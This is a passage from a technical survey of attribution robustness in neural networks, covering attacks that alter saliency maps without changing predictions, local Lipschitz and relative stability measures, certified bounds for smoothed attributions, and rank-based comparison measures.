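# Attribution robustness: how the stability of neural network explanations is measured and trained

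## What a stable explanation is, and how instability was shown

An attribution is a vector of scores for how much each input feature mattered to one of a neural network's predictions. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. Attribution robustness is the property that this map stays much the same when the input changes too little to notice and the predicted class does not change. Ordinary image classifiers mostly lack it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the idea of attacking a network's explanation without changing its prediction, and researchers have since looked for ways to measure the instability, explain it and train it away. The problem is still open. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial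 Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, describe attributions based on gradients or on transformers' attention weights as vulnerable to invisible manipulations.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier. If the score of class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, then the size of each weight is a natural measure of how important its pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives

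$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Each entry of the gradient measures how fast the class score would change if one pixel alone changed very slightly. The absolute value of the entry is that pixel's score. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map.

The input gradient is a local quantity, so it can miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so it assigns zero attribution to the function's only variable.

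Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

With the baseline $x'=0$ in the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. IG scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

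A third method, SmoothGrad, averages the input gradients of many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justified this in *SmoothGrad* with an early observation of the instability. They took an image and a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from it, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The derivative fluctuated sharply even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. They suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps is local variation of this kind, with no meaning for the prediction.

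### Budgets, norms and adversarial training

Researchers need a numerical limit on what counts as "too small to notice" before they can test it. They usually set a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest allowed change to the input in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the change to each pixel separately, so every pixel may change at once by up to $\epsilon$. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets each pixel change by about 3% of the scale. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so it limits the total change, which may be large at a few pixels or slight at very many. Researchers use these norms as proxies for what a person sees because they are easy to compute with, but neither measures human perception itself.

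The budgets come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

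Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of images $x$ with their labels $y$, $L$ for the training loss and $\mathcal S$ for the set of changes within the budget. The formula describes adversarial training. The inner maximisation finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside the budget if it has left.

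In 2017, the best network trained with this method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was only 46%. Attacks on explanations use much the same search, but maximise the change in the attribution instead of the loss.

### Nearly the same input, the same class, a similar map

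Write $A(x)$ for the attribution of the network's prediction at $x$, and $D$ for some measure of the difference between two attributions. The network's attribution is robust at $x$ if, for every $\tilde x$,

$$\|\tilde x - x\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{class}(\tilde x)=\mathrm{class}(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\big(A(x),A(\tilde x)\big)\ \text{is small}.$$

The definition has three conditions: the inputs are nearly indistinguishable, the predicted class is the same, and the attributions are similar. The class must be the same because a map may correctly change when the prediction does, since there is then a different decision to explain. The definition doesn't specify which $D$ to use or how small it must be, and that choice matters a good deal.

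An attribution attack searches within the budget for an input that breaks the similarity of the maps while meeting the other two conditions. A successful attack shows that the explanation is unstable at that input, but a failed one is only weak evidence of stability, because a better search might have succeeded. Some later work therefore looks for proofs of stability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for instance, constructs attribution maps that are guaranteed not to change under any input perturbation within a stated $\ell_2$ radius.

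Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that requiring two inputs to have the same predicted class is too loose. The network's score for that class can still differ a lot between them, so a changed map may simply reflect a changed computation. They would also require the class scores to stay close, $|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta$, so that the test evaluates the attribution method rather than how well the network was trained. They show, too, that the class condition needs checking every time. For one example image, the network misclassified about half of the copies made with uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when the limit was 0.06.

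The objection works well against blaming the attribution method for an unstable map, but less well against the practical worry. Someone who acts on the explanation typically sees the predicted class and the map, and has no reason to compare class scores between two images that look identical.

Neither attribution robustness nor prediction robustness implies the other. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector $w$ at every input, so the attribution map is always the same. Yet an attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the class score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and over tens of thousands of pixels that can easily be enough to change the class. A network can also keep its prediction under every perturbation within the budget while its attribution scores are rearranged, so a defence against misclassification does not automatically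 protect the explanation. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the input direction that changes the attribution map fastest with the one that changes the class score fastest, and reported that the two tend to be orthogonal.

Some attribution methods also give different answers on the same input because they use random sampling. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates each feature's share of the prediction by running the model on randomly masked versions of the input, and a second run draws different masks. More samples reduce this sampling error. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that for a closely related estimator, which samples random orderings of the features, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The input gradient has no such randomness, and neither does IG with a fixed baseline and number of steps, so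 any change in their maps comes from the change in the input. With SmoothGrad or KernelSHAP, a careful tester would rerun the method on the unchanged input to see how much of the change is due to chance.

Disagreement between attribution methods is also distinct from instability, because two explanations can differ widely while each is robust. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They show that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, using the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. IG with the baseline $(0,0)$ splits the credit evenly, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives all the credit to the second feature, $(0,1)$, because only that feature changes between the baseline and the input. Both attributions are stable, since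 moving the input to $(1.01,\,0.99)$ changes no score under either baseline by more than 0.01.

### The experiment of 2017

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their paper in 2017, and the AAAI conference published it in 2019. They sampled 512 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using only images that SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained classifier, labelled correctly. They computed three attribution maps for each image, using the input gradient, IG and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the credit for the difference back through the layers. They divided each map by its total so that only the relative importance of pixels counted.

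The attack is a constrained maximisation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(A(x),\,A(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta)=\mathrm{class}(x).$$

The attack has several versions, each with a different $D$. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest. The mass-centre attack treats the map as weight spread over the image and moves its centre of gravity as far as possible. The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region the attacker picks. Each version changes the image in small steps within the budget and keeps the result whose map changed most, among those the network still puts in the original class.

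As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues changed every pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. At a budget of 8, the average overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after the change was under 30% for all three attribution methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both this overlap and the correlation between the full pixel rankings far more than random noise did. The predicted labels stayed the same, and the network's confidence barely changed. IG was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, though the attacks succeeded against it too.

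The random-noise figure calls for the most caution of these results, although it seems the most alarming because the noise was not targeted. The paper itself reports that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed them only in local pockets. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, later ran the same attacks on SqueezeNet and ImageNet and found the same steep fall in overlap under random noise. They put much of the fall down to the measure, which counts a shift of one or two pixels as a complete miss.

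The deliberate attacks are harder to dismiss because they can move the whole map. In one example, SqueezeNet still correctly recognises a trailer truck after a targeted attack at budget 8, but the scores for all three methods shift to a cloud above the truck. The paper reports no aggregate figure for the targeted attack, since someone has to choose a region for every picture. Across the 512 images, the mass-centre attack displaced the centre of the map further than random noise or the top-k attack did.

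The finding extended beyond one small network. Ghorbani and colleagues repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10 with a network of their own and found the same pattern in milder form, which fits their argument that fragility grows with the number of input dimensions. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to text. They replaced words with near-synonyms, kept only sentences that the model still labelled as before, and searched for the replacements that changed the word scores most. On a set of film reviews, with IG and the compact language model DistilBERT, the rank correlation between the old and new word scores was 0.65 when they had swapped fewer than a tenth of the words. Random replacements gave 0.80, so here too a good part of the drop occurred without any search.

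The definition fits text less well, because readers notice a swapped word and the inputs are close in meaning at best. In one of their examples, three swaps turn "a sometimes tedious film" into "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. Kiourti and colleagues have such cases in mind when they ask that the output stay close as well as the class. The image results have less of this weakness because the confidence moved so little.

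### Acting on an unstable explanation

The 2017 paper opens with an example from pathology. A model classifies a tissue image as malignant, and the attribution map highlights one part of it. A clinician might examine that part more closely, direct treatment at it, take a biopsy there, or look for the same feature in other patients. A second image could look identical to the first and also be classified as malignant, but have a map that highlights a very different part. Both diagnoses would be correct, so a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal a problem, but a clinician who followed the second map would take the biopsy from a different place.

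Each map may well correctly describe the gradient at its own image, as Ghorbani and colleagues point out, but the clinician still cannot tell from the maps which part of the tissue to sample.

The small systematic changes in the second image could also come from measurement bias, as Ghorbani and colleagues mention, rather than from an attacker. The random-noise result suggests that ordinary differences between two recordings of the same slide would change at least the fine ranking of pixels. An attacker could do more harm by drawing attention away from the features that matter, or towards ones of their choosing. The people relying on the model would have little chance of noticing, because its predictions would look normal.

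## Measuring how far an attribution moves: local Lipschitz estimates and relative stability

A pair of heat maps can show that an explanation is unstable, but comparing methods across hundreds of inputs requires a numerical measure. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the input that caused it. Later measures mostly differ in what they divide by. Recent work, such as *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), still starts from these definitions.

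### The largest ratio near one input

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treated the attribution $A$ as the function and looked for the constant near one input at a time. The local Lipschitz estimate at $x$ is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|A(x)-A(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2}.$$

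An estimate of 3 means that a search within the radius $\epsilon$ found an input whose attribution moved three times as far as the input did. Higher estimates mean less stable attributions.

They rejected a single constant for the whole input space because there is no reason for very different inputs to share an explanation. A seemingly stronger reason is that this global constant may come from an input that nobody will ever give the model, so it is of little use to someone reading one particular explanation. The global constant equals the largest local constant anywhere, because the attribution's average rate of change along the straight line between two distant inputs can't exceed its rate on the steepest short stretch of that line.

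For some data a small continuous change has no meaning. A record with a yes-or-no field, for instance, has nothing between yes and no. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also defined a finite-sample version, which compares $x_i$ only with real examples from a dataset $X$:

$$\tilde L_X(x_i)=\max_{x_j\in X,\;\|x_i-x_j\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|A(x_i)-A(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}.$$

This version needs no search, since a computer can check every pair. It is a weaker test, though, because it depends on how densely the data lie. Two photographs in a test set are almost never within a small $\epsilon$ of each other, so there are usually no pairs to take the maximum over.

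Neither formula requires the predicted class to stay the same, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were thinking of changes too small to affect the prediction much. Later researchers added that requirement.

### The measurements of 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set $\epsilon=0.1$ and searched with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next input to try. In practice, they let each feature change by up to 0.1, which is easier to search than a round ball. Each search could call the attribution method up to 200 times, or 40 times for LIME and SHAP, which are slow. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input, fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. SHAP is the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP.

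They began with tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a public benchmark collection. They trained random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, and explained 200 test points with LIME and SHAP, though one figure caption gives 100. The other methods need gradients or internal activations, so they do not work on random forests. In one example from the Boston dataset, two nearly identical inputs had considerably different explanations.

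The experiment on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants with categorical variables, used the finite-sample version on a test set of about 600 people, with a logistic regression classifier.

The experiment on MNIST digits could include all the methods because the model was a convolutional network. Random noise barely changed the probability of the predicted class but changed the explanations a good deal, sometimes dramatically for LIME and for occlusion, which hides parts of the image and records how the output responds. In a search for the worst case on 100 test digits, every method was affected, LIME most of all. On images, LIME scores whole patches rather than single pixels, so a patch that enters or leaves the explanation changes the scores of many pixels at once.

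The search took too much computation to run on a whole test set of full-size photographs, so it was run on only a few. The clearest case is a photograph of a bull mastiff, classified by a ResNet, a standard deep image network. The search for the input gradient's largest ratio produced a copy that a person could hardly tell from the original. The attribution map changed markedly, but the network's probability for the class only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, so a changed prediction can hardly be the reason.

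Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that only query the model, like LIME, are less stable than methods that use gradients. Their search used a fifth as many calls for LIME and SHAP, which should have made these methods look more stable, if anything. Sampling noise is harder to rule out. LIME draws randomly perturbed copies of the input, so two runs on the same input can differ, and dividing that difference by a very small distance gives a very large ratio. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report rerunning LIME on unchanged inputs to measure how much this noise contributed to the ratio.

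The comparison between methods also has a problem of scale. The ratio has been called unitless, but doubling every score a method gives doubles its estimate, and the formula does not put LIME's weights and a network's gradients on a common scale.

### What a search can miss

The function $f(x)=|x|$ shows how far an estimate can fall below the true value. A network with two ReLU units computes it exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The input gradient is $1$ for $x>0$ and $-1$ for $x<0$. At $x=0.01$ with a radius of $0.1$, the search covers the interval from $-0.09$ to $0.11$.

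| Input tried | Distance from 0.01 | Change in gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.09 | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| −0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| −0.001 | 0.011 | 2 | about 182 |
| just below 0 | just over 0.01 | 2 | just under 200 |

The supremum is 200, but a search that stops at the left edge of the interval returns 20. Any search gives only a lower bound on the true constant. The chance of getting within 5% of the true value is about 41% with 200 uniformly random tries and about 10% with 40. Bayesian optimisation should do better than random search here, but this problem has only one dimension, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

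The radius matters just as much. If it shrinks to 0.005, the interval no longer reaches zero, so the gradient is constant and the ratio is 0. If the radius stays at 0.1 and the input moves from 0.01 to 0.001, the supremum rises from 200 to 2,000, and it grows without limit as the input approaches the kink. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the ratio can be unbounded for the gradients of ReLU networks, which jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

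The estimate also depends on the units of the input. Suppose someone stores pixel brightness on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusts the network to match. The picture and the network are in effect the same, but each gradient becomes 255 times smaller and each distance 255 times larger, so the estimate for the input gradient falls by a factor of 65,025. For IG, whose scores are in the units of the output, it falls by a factor of 255. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal and treat the estimates as relative. Such comparisons work only if the radius, input scale and search effort are the same for both estimates, and the scores are on comparable scales.

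### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le r}\|A(\tilde x)-A(x)\|.$$

Max-sensitivity at radius $r$ cannot exceed $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant, because the attribution can change by at most the largest ratio times the largest distance. But a bound on max-sensitivity does not bound the Lipschitz constant. For $|x|$, max-sensitivity at radius 0.1 is 2 however close the input lies to the kink, while the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit.

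Yeh and colleagues favor this measure mainly because random sampling estimates it reliably. In the example, 45% of the interval lies to the left of zero and every point there gives the maximum value of 2, so ten random samples include at least one of these points 99.7% of the time. For deep networks, an estimate from random samples may still be far below the formula's maximum, because the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues moved attribution maps much further than random noise of the same size did.

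Max-sensitivity still depends on the scale of the scores. Also, a method that returns the same map for every input has a max-sensitivity and a local Lipschitz estimate of zero, the lowest possible value, though the map is useless as an explanation. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in max-sensitivity and therefore paired it with infidelity, the average squared error in using the attribution to predict how the output responds to larger changes in the input.

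### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, criticised the local Lipschitz estimate for two reasons. It measures absolute changes, which are not comparable across attribution methods because their scores have very different sizes. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way at two nearby inputs. They argue that if the model's behaviour differs between the two inputs, a good explanation should differ too.

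Their three measures share a numerator, the relative change in the attribution:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{A(x)-A(\tilde x)}{A(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\big(d(x,\tilde x),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

The division by $A(x)$ is element by element, so each feature's change counts as a proportion of its original score. The maximum runs over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The choice of $d$ gives relative input stability (RIS), relative representation stability (RRS) or relative output stability (ROS):

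$$d_{\mathrm{RIS}}=\left\|\frac{x-\tilde x}{x}\right\|_p,\qquad d_{\mathrm{RRS}}=\left\|\frac{R(x)-R(\tilde x)}{R(x)}\right\|_p,\qquad d_{\mathrm{ROS}}=\|h(x)-h(\tilde x)\|_p .$$

Here $R$ is the model's internal representation, such as the activations of a hidden layer, and $h$ is its vector of logits, the class scores before they become probabilities. Higher values of all three measures mean a less stable attribution, despite the word "stability" in their names.

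RIS uses relative changes, which makes features with different units comparable. In a table of loan applicants, for example, a change of 10 is small for an income in dollars but large for an age in years.

RRS accounts for cases where a model predicts the same class for two similar inputs but processes them differently. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on a toy dataset of circles. When they slightly perturbed some test points, the network kept its predictions, but for some of the perturbed points the hidden activations moved far from those of the original and resembled those of the other class. RRS divides the change in the attribution by the size of the change in the hidden activations.

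For users who can't see inside the model, ROS makes a similar correction using only the logits. Unlike the other two measures, it divides by an absolute change, so its value depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doesn't change the predicted classes or the relative changes in a gradient attribution, but it halves ROS.

Because the numerator measures relative change, features that hardly matter can dominate the result. Suppose an important feature's score drops from 0.5 to 0.4 while an unimportant one's rises from 0.001 to 0.011. The first change contributes 0.2 to the numerator and the second contributes 10. The formula is also undefined when a score is exactly zero, because the numerator divides by the score and only the denominator has a floor. Zero scores are common in images. With IG and a black baseline, every black pixel has a score of exactly zero, and most of an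 MNIST image is black. Anyone applying the measure to such images has to add a constant to the divisor, and the result will depend on that constant.

A very small change in the output also inflates ROS. An attribution that changes by 20% gives a ratio of 0.2 if the logits move by 1 and a ratio of 200 if they move by 0.001. This is partly reasonable, since an explanation has less reason to change when the output hasn't. But once the change in the logits is smaller than $\epsilon_{\min}$, the ratio depends on this arbitrary floor, and lowering it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ can multiply the value by 100. Comparing models is also difficult, because training that stabilizes the outputs, as adversarial training can, shrinks the denominator, so ROS may rise even when the attribution moves less.

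Agarwal and colleagues proved that the measures bound one another. A layer with Lipschitz constant $L_1$ can't move its representation by more than $L_1$ times the change in the input, which leads to

$$\mathrm{RIS}<\lambda_1 L_1\times\mathrm{RRS},$$

with $\lambda_1$ a further constant. A similar inequality limits RRS by ROS. In their test on a neural network the first bound held every time, but it was on average 233% higher than the measured value, more than three times as large.

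They compared six attribution methods and a random assignment of scores on three tabular datasets, covering bank credit, bail decisions and income. For each dataset they took 100 test points and made 50 random perturbations of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average. All the methods had lower median values on RIS than on RRS or ROS, but we can infer little about the methods from this, since the denominators measure different quantities. Because the perturbations were only a random sample, the reported maxima are again lower bounds.

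### Choosing the comparison inputs by the model's output

Instead of dividing by the change in the output, Kiourti and colleagues restrict which inputs may enter the comparison. They write the requirement that class scores stay close into the set of similar inputs, and average over that set:

$$S(x)=\big\{\tilde x:\ |F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta,\ \ \|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho\big\},\qquad \mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim S(x)}\,\|A(x)-A(\tilde x)\|_2 .$$

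$F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. OSR stands for output similarity-based robustness, and lower values mean a more stable attribution. OSR is an average, so it describes typical behavior near an input and may hide a rare but severe change.

Sampling from $S(x)$ is hard because random noise often changes the class, so they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each input gets its own GAN, and the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of that input, so the generator learns to make near-copies. The loss also includes terms involving the class and its logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

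The test of OSR compares two networks on each of three datasets, one well trained and one stopped after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. The premise is that a measure of the attribution method should rank the methods in the same order on both networks. An older sensitivity measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples, failed this test. It ranked IG last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the other. OSR gave the same order on both networks for every dataset.

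The ranking may be consistent across networks because the methods differ in the typical size of their scores. OSR uses raw distances between attributions, so a method that produces small scores will tend to look robust on any network. Kiourti and colleagues would need to normalise the scores to tell whether the ranking reflects robustness or score size.

The choice of $\delta$ also weakens the proposal. The paper objects that the usual class condition is too loose, yet its reported experiments set $\delta$ to 5. If one logit falls by 5 while the others stay fixed, the odds of that class fall by a factor of about 148. The paper defends a large $\delta$ by arguing that the class condition limits the logit anyway, but this brings back much of the looseness it wanted to remove. As printed, the extra loss term for the logit reaches zero only when the logit has dropped by $\delta$ or more, so it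 pushes the generated images away from the original output.

Low values may not always be desirable. In one of their side results, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity, which they measure by removing groups of features and checking whether the change in the output matches the attribution scores.

In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, widened the question to other ordinary changes besides noise in the input. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

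$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},\qquad \Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[D\big(A(x),A_\tau(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is a small random change, $A_\tau$ the attribution after it, and $D$ a measure of difference. An ERI of 1 means that the attribution never moved. In one version $\tau$ adds noise to the input. Other versions retrain the model slightly, move to the next time step of a sequence, shift the data distribution or add a redundant feature. The last rests on the idea that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't alter which factor counts as important.

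The index is easy to read because it always lies between 0 and 1, but it has the same problem of scale unless $D$ ignores the size of the scores. An average change of 1 gives an ERI of 0.5. Dividing all the scores by 10 reduces the change to 0.1 and raises the ERI to 0.91.

Sengupta and colleagues tested explanations on brain recordings, movement-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10. Methods based on gradients and on SHAP were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information scored higher. The paper describes mutual information as a reference baseline that gives no attribution for individual inputs. A score computed once for a whole dataset can't change when a single input does, so its high ERI under input noise follows from how it is computed, like the stability of Yeh and colleagues' constant map.

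### Bounds proved for smoothed attributions

A proof would cover every input within the radius, which these estimates do not. Smoothing makes such a proof possible because it averages the attribution over a neighbourhood of the input. When the input moves slightly, the old and new neighbourhoods mostly overlap, so the average changes little.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this to bound SmoothGrad. They assume that the input gradient of $f$ is never longer than some $G$ and that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. They also take the exact average over infinitely many noisy copies,

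$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(a)\big].$$

SmoothGrad averages gradients over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, centered on the input $x$. When $x$ moves to $\tilde x$, the noise distribution moves with it, and the average can change only to the extent that the old and new distributions fail to overlap. One theorem states that if the gradients have norm at most $G$, SmoothGrad is Lipschitz with constant $G/(2\sigma)$.

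That constant is too small by a factor of up to about 1.6. The proof equates the area between two probability densities with their total variation distance, which is only half of that area. The function $|x|$ is a counterexample. Its gradient has length 1, so the theorem would limit the slope of the smoothed gradient to $0.5/\sigma$, but at zero the slope is about $0.80/\sigma$. With the missing factor of 2 restored, the same argument gives

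$$\|\mathrm{SG}(x)-\mathrm{SG}(\tilde x)\|_2\le\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x-\tilde x\|_2 ,$$

which holds at every input and does not depend on the number of features.

For $|x|$ at $0.01$ with $\sigma=0.1$, smoothing lowers the local Lipschitz constant from 200 to about 8. It also changes the attribution from 1, the gradient at that point, to 0.08, because nearly half of the noisy copies fall on the other side of zero. Yeh and colleagues showed that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't make infidelity worse. Sarpong and Commey reconcile this result with the large change in the example by explaining that describing the function at the input conflicts with describing it on average over the neighbourhood, which is what SmoothGrad does.

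A program can average only finitely many copies, and Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues show that the number needed for a given accuracy grows with $G^2$ and only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, SmoothGrad stabilized with about 200 copies, but they used small networks on tabular data with at most 15 features. A deep image network may have a very large $G$, in which case the bound still holds but gives only a weak guarantee.

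They also proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME give the same scores on average, so the bound covers both. The simplified version works on continuous features, weights all samples equally and fits a plain linear model. It differs from the patch-based LIME that performed badly on MNIST in 2018.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, aimed for a certificate that applies to a particular input. They average an attribution over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around it, and write the result as $h(x)$. Their measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two attributions, which is unaffected by the overall size of the scores. They assume that the original attribution is never longer than $M$. If an attacker moves the input by $\epsilon$, the ball moves too, and $h$ can change by at most

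$$a_{\max}=M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that lies in one of the two balls but not in both. From this they conclude that the cosine similarity is at least $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2+a_{\max}^2}$, whatever the architecture of the network.

The bound on the change is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Wang and Kong take the worst change to be one at right angles to $h$, when a change that also points slightly backwards turns it further. Let $h=(1,0)$ and $a_{\max}=0.6$. A change at right angles gives $(1,\,0.6)$ and a cosine of about 0.86. The change $(-0.36,\,0.48)$ has the same length and gives $(0.64,\,0.48)$, with a cosine of 0.80. The correct lower limit is

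$$\cos\big(h(x),h(\tilde x)\big)\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\frac{a_{\max}^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}}\qquad\text{if } a_{\max}<\|h(x)\|,$$

and otherwise the argument guarantees nothing.

The condition at the end is hard to meet. An average of vectors no longer than $M$ is no longer than $M$, so $a_{\max}$ can be smaller than $\|h\|$ only if $V_U$ is smaller than $V_S$. The two balls must therefore share more than half their volume, but in high dimensions even a small shift leaves most of their volume unshared unless the radius is large. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and an attack budget of 0.5, the radius must exceed about 10.4, which means noise of roughly 0.37 in a typical pixel if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Wang and Kong report that a radius of 5.0 to 5.2, depending on the network, is enough to guarantee a similarity of 0.9 at this budget, but their proof does not support that figure.

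The attack experiments don't depend on the proof. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between IG scores before and after an attack was 0.17. For the smoothed version of IG, attacked directly, it was 0.38. Smoothing the input gradient raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.17. On networks already trained to resist such attacks, smoothing made little difference or lowered the correlation slightly.

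## Measuring whether the important features stay the same: top-k overlap and rank correlation

Unlike distances between attributions, rankings don't depend on scale, because doubling every score leaves the order of the features unchanged. They are also closer to how people read a heat map, since most readers look for the brightest areas and ignore the numbers. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore measured their attacks with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all features, and top-k overlap, which compares only the k most important. Most later work on attribution attacks and defences has used these two measures or Kendall's rank correlation.

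### Four ways to compare two maps

Let $S_k$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scored features before the input changes, and $T_k$ the set afterwards. Top-k overlap is the share of features that stay in the set:

$$\frac{|S_k\cap T_k|}{k}.$$

Top-$k$ overlap ignores the size of the scores, the order of features within the top $k$, and the order of those below it. With $k=1{,}000$, a pixel that drops from rank 1,000 to rank 1,001 counts as lost, just like one that drops to last place.

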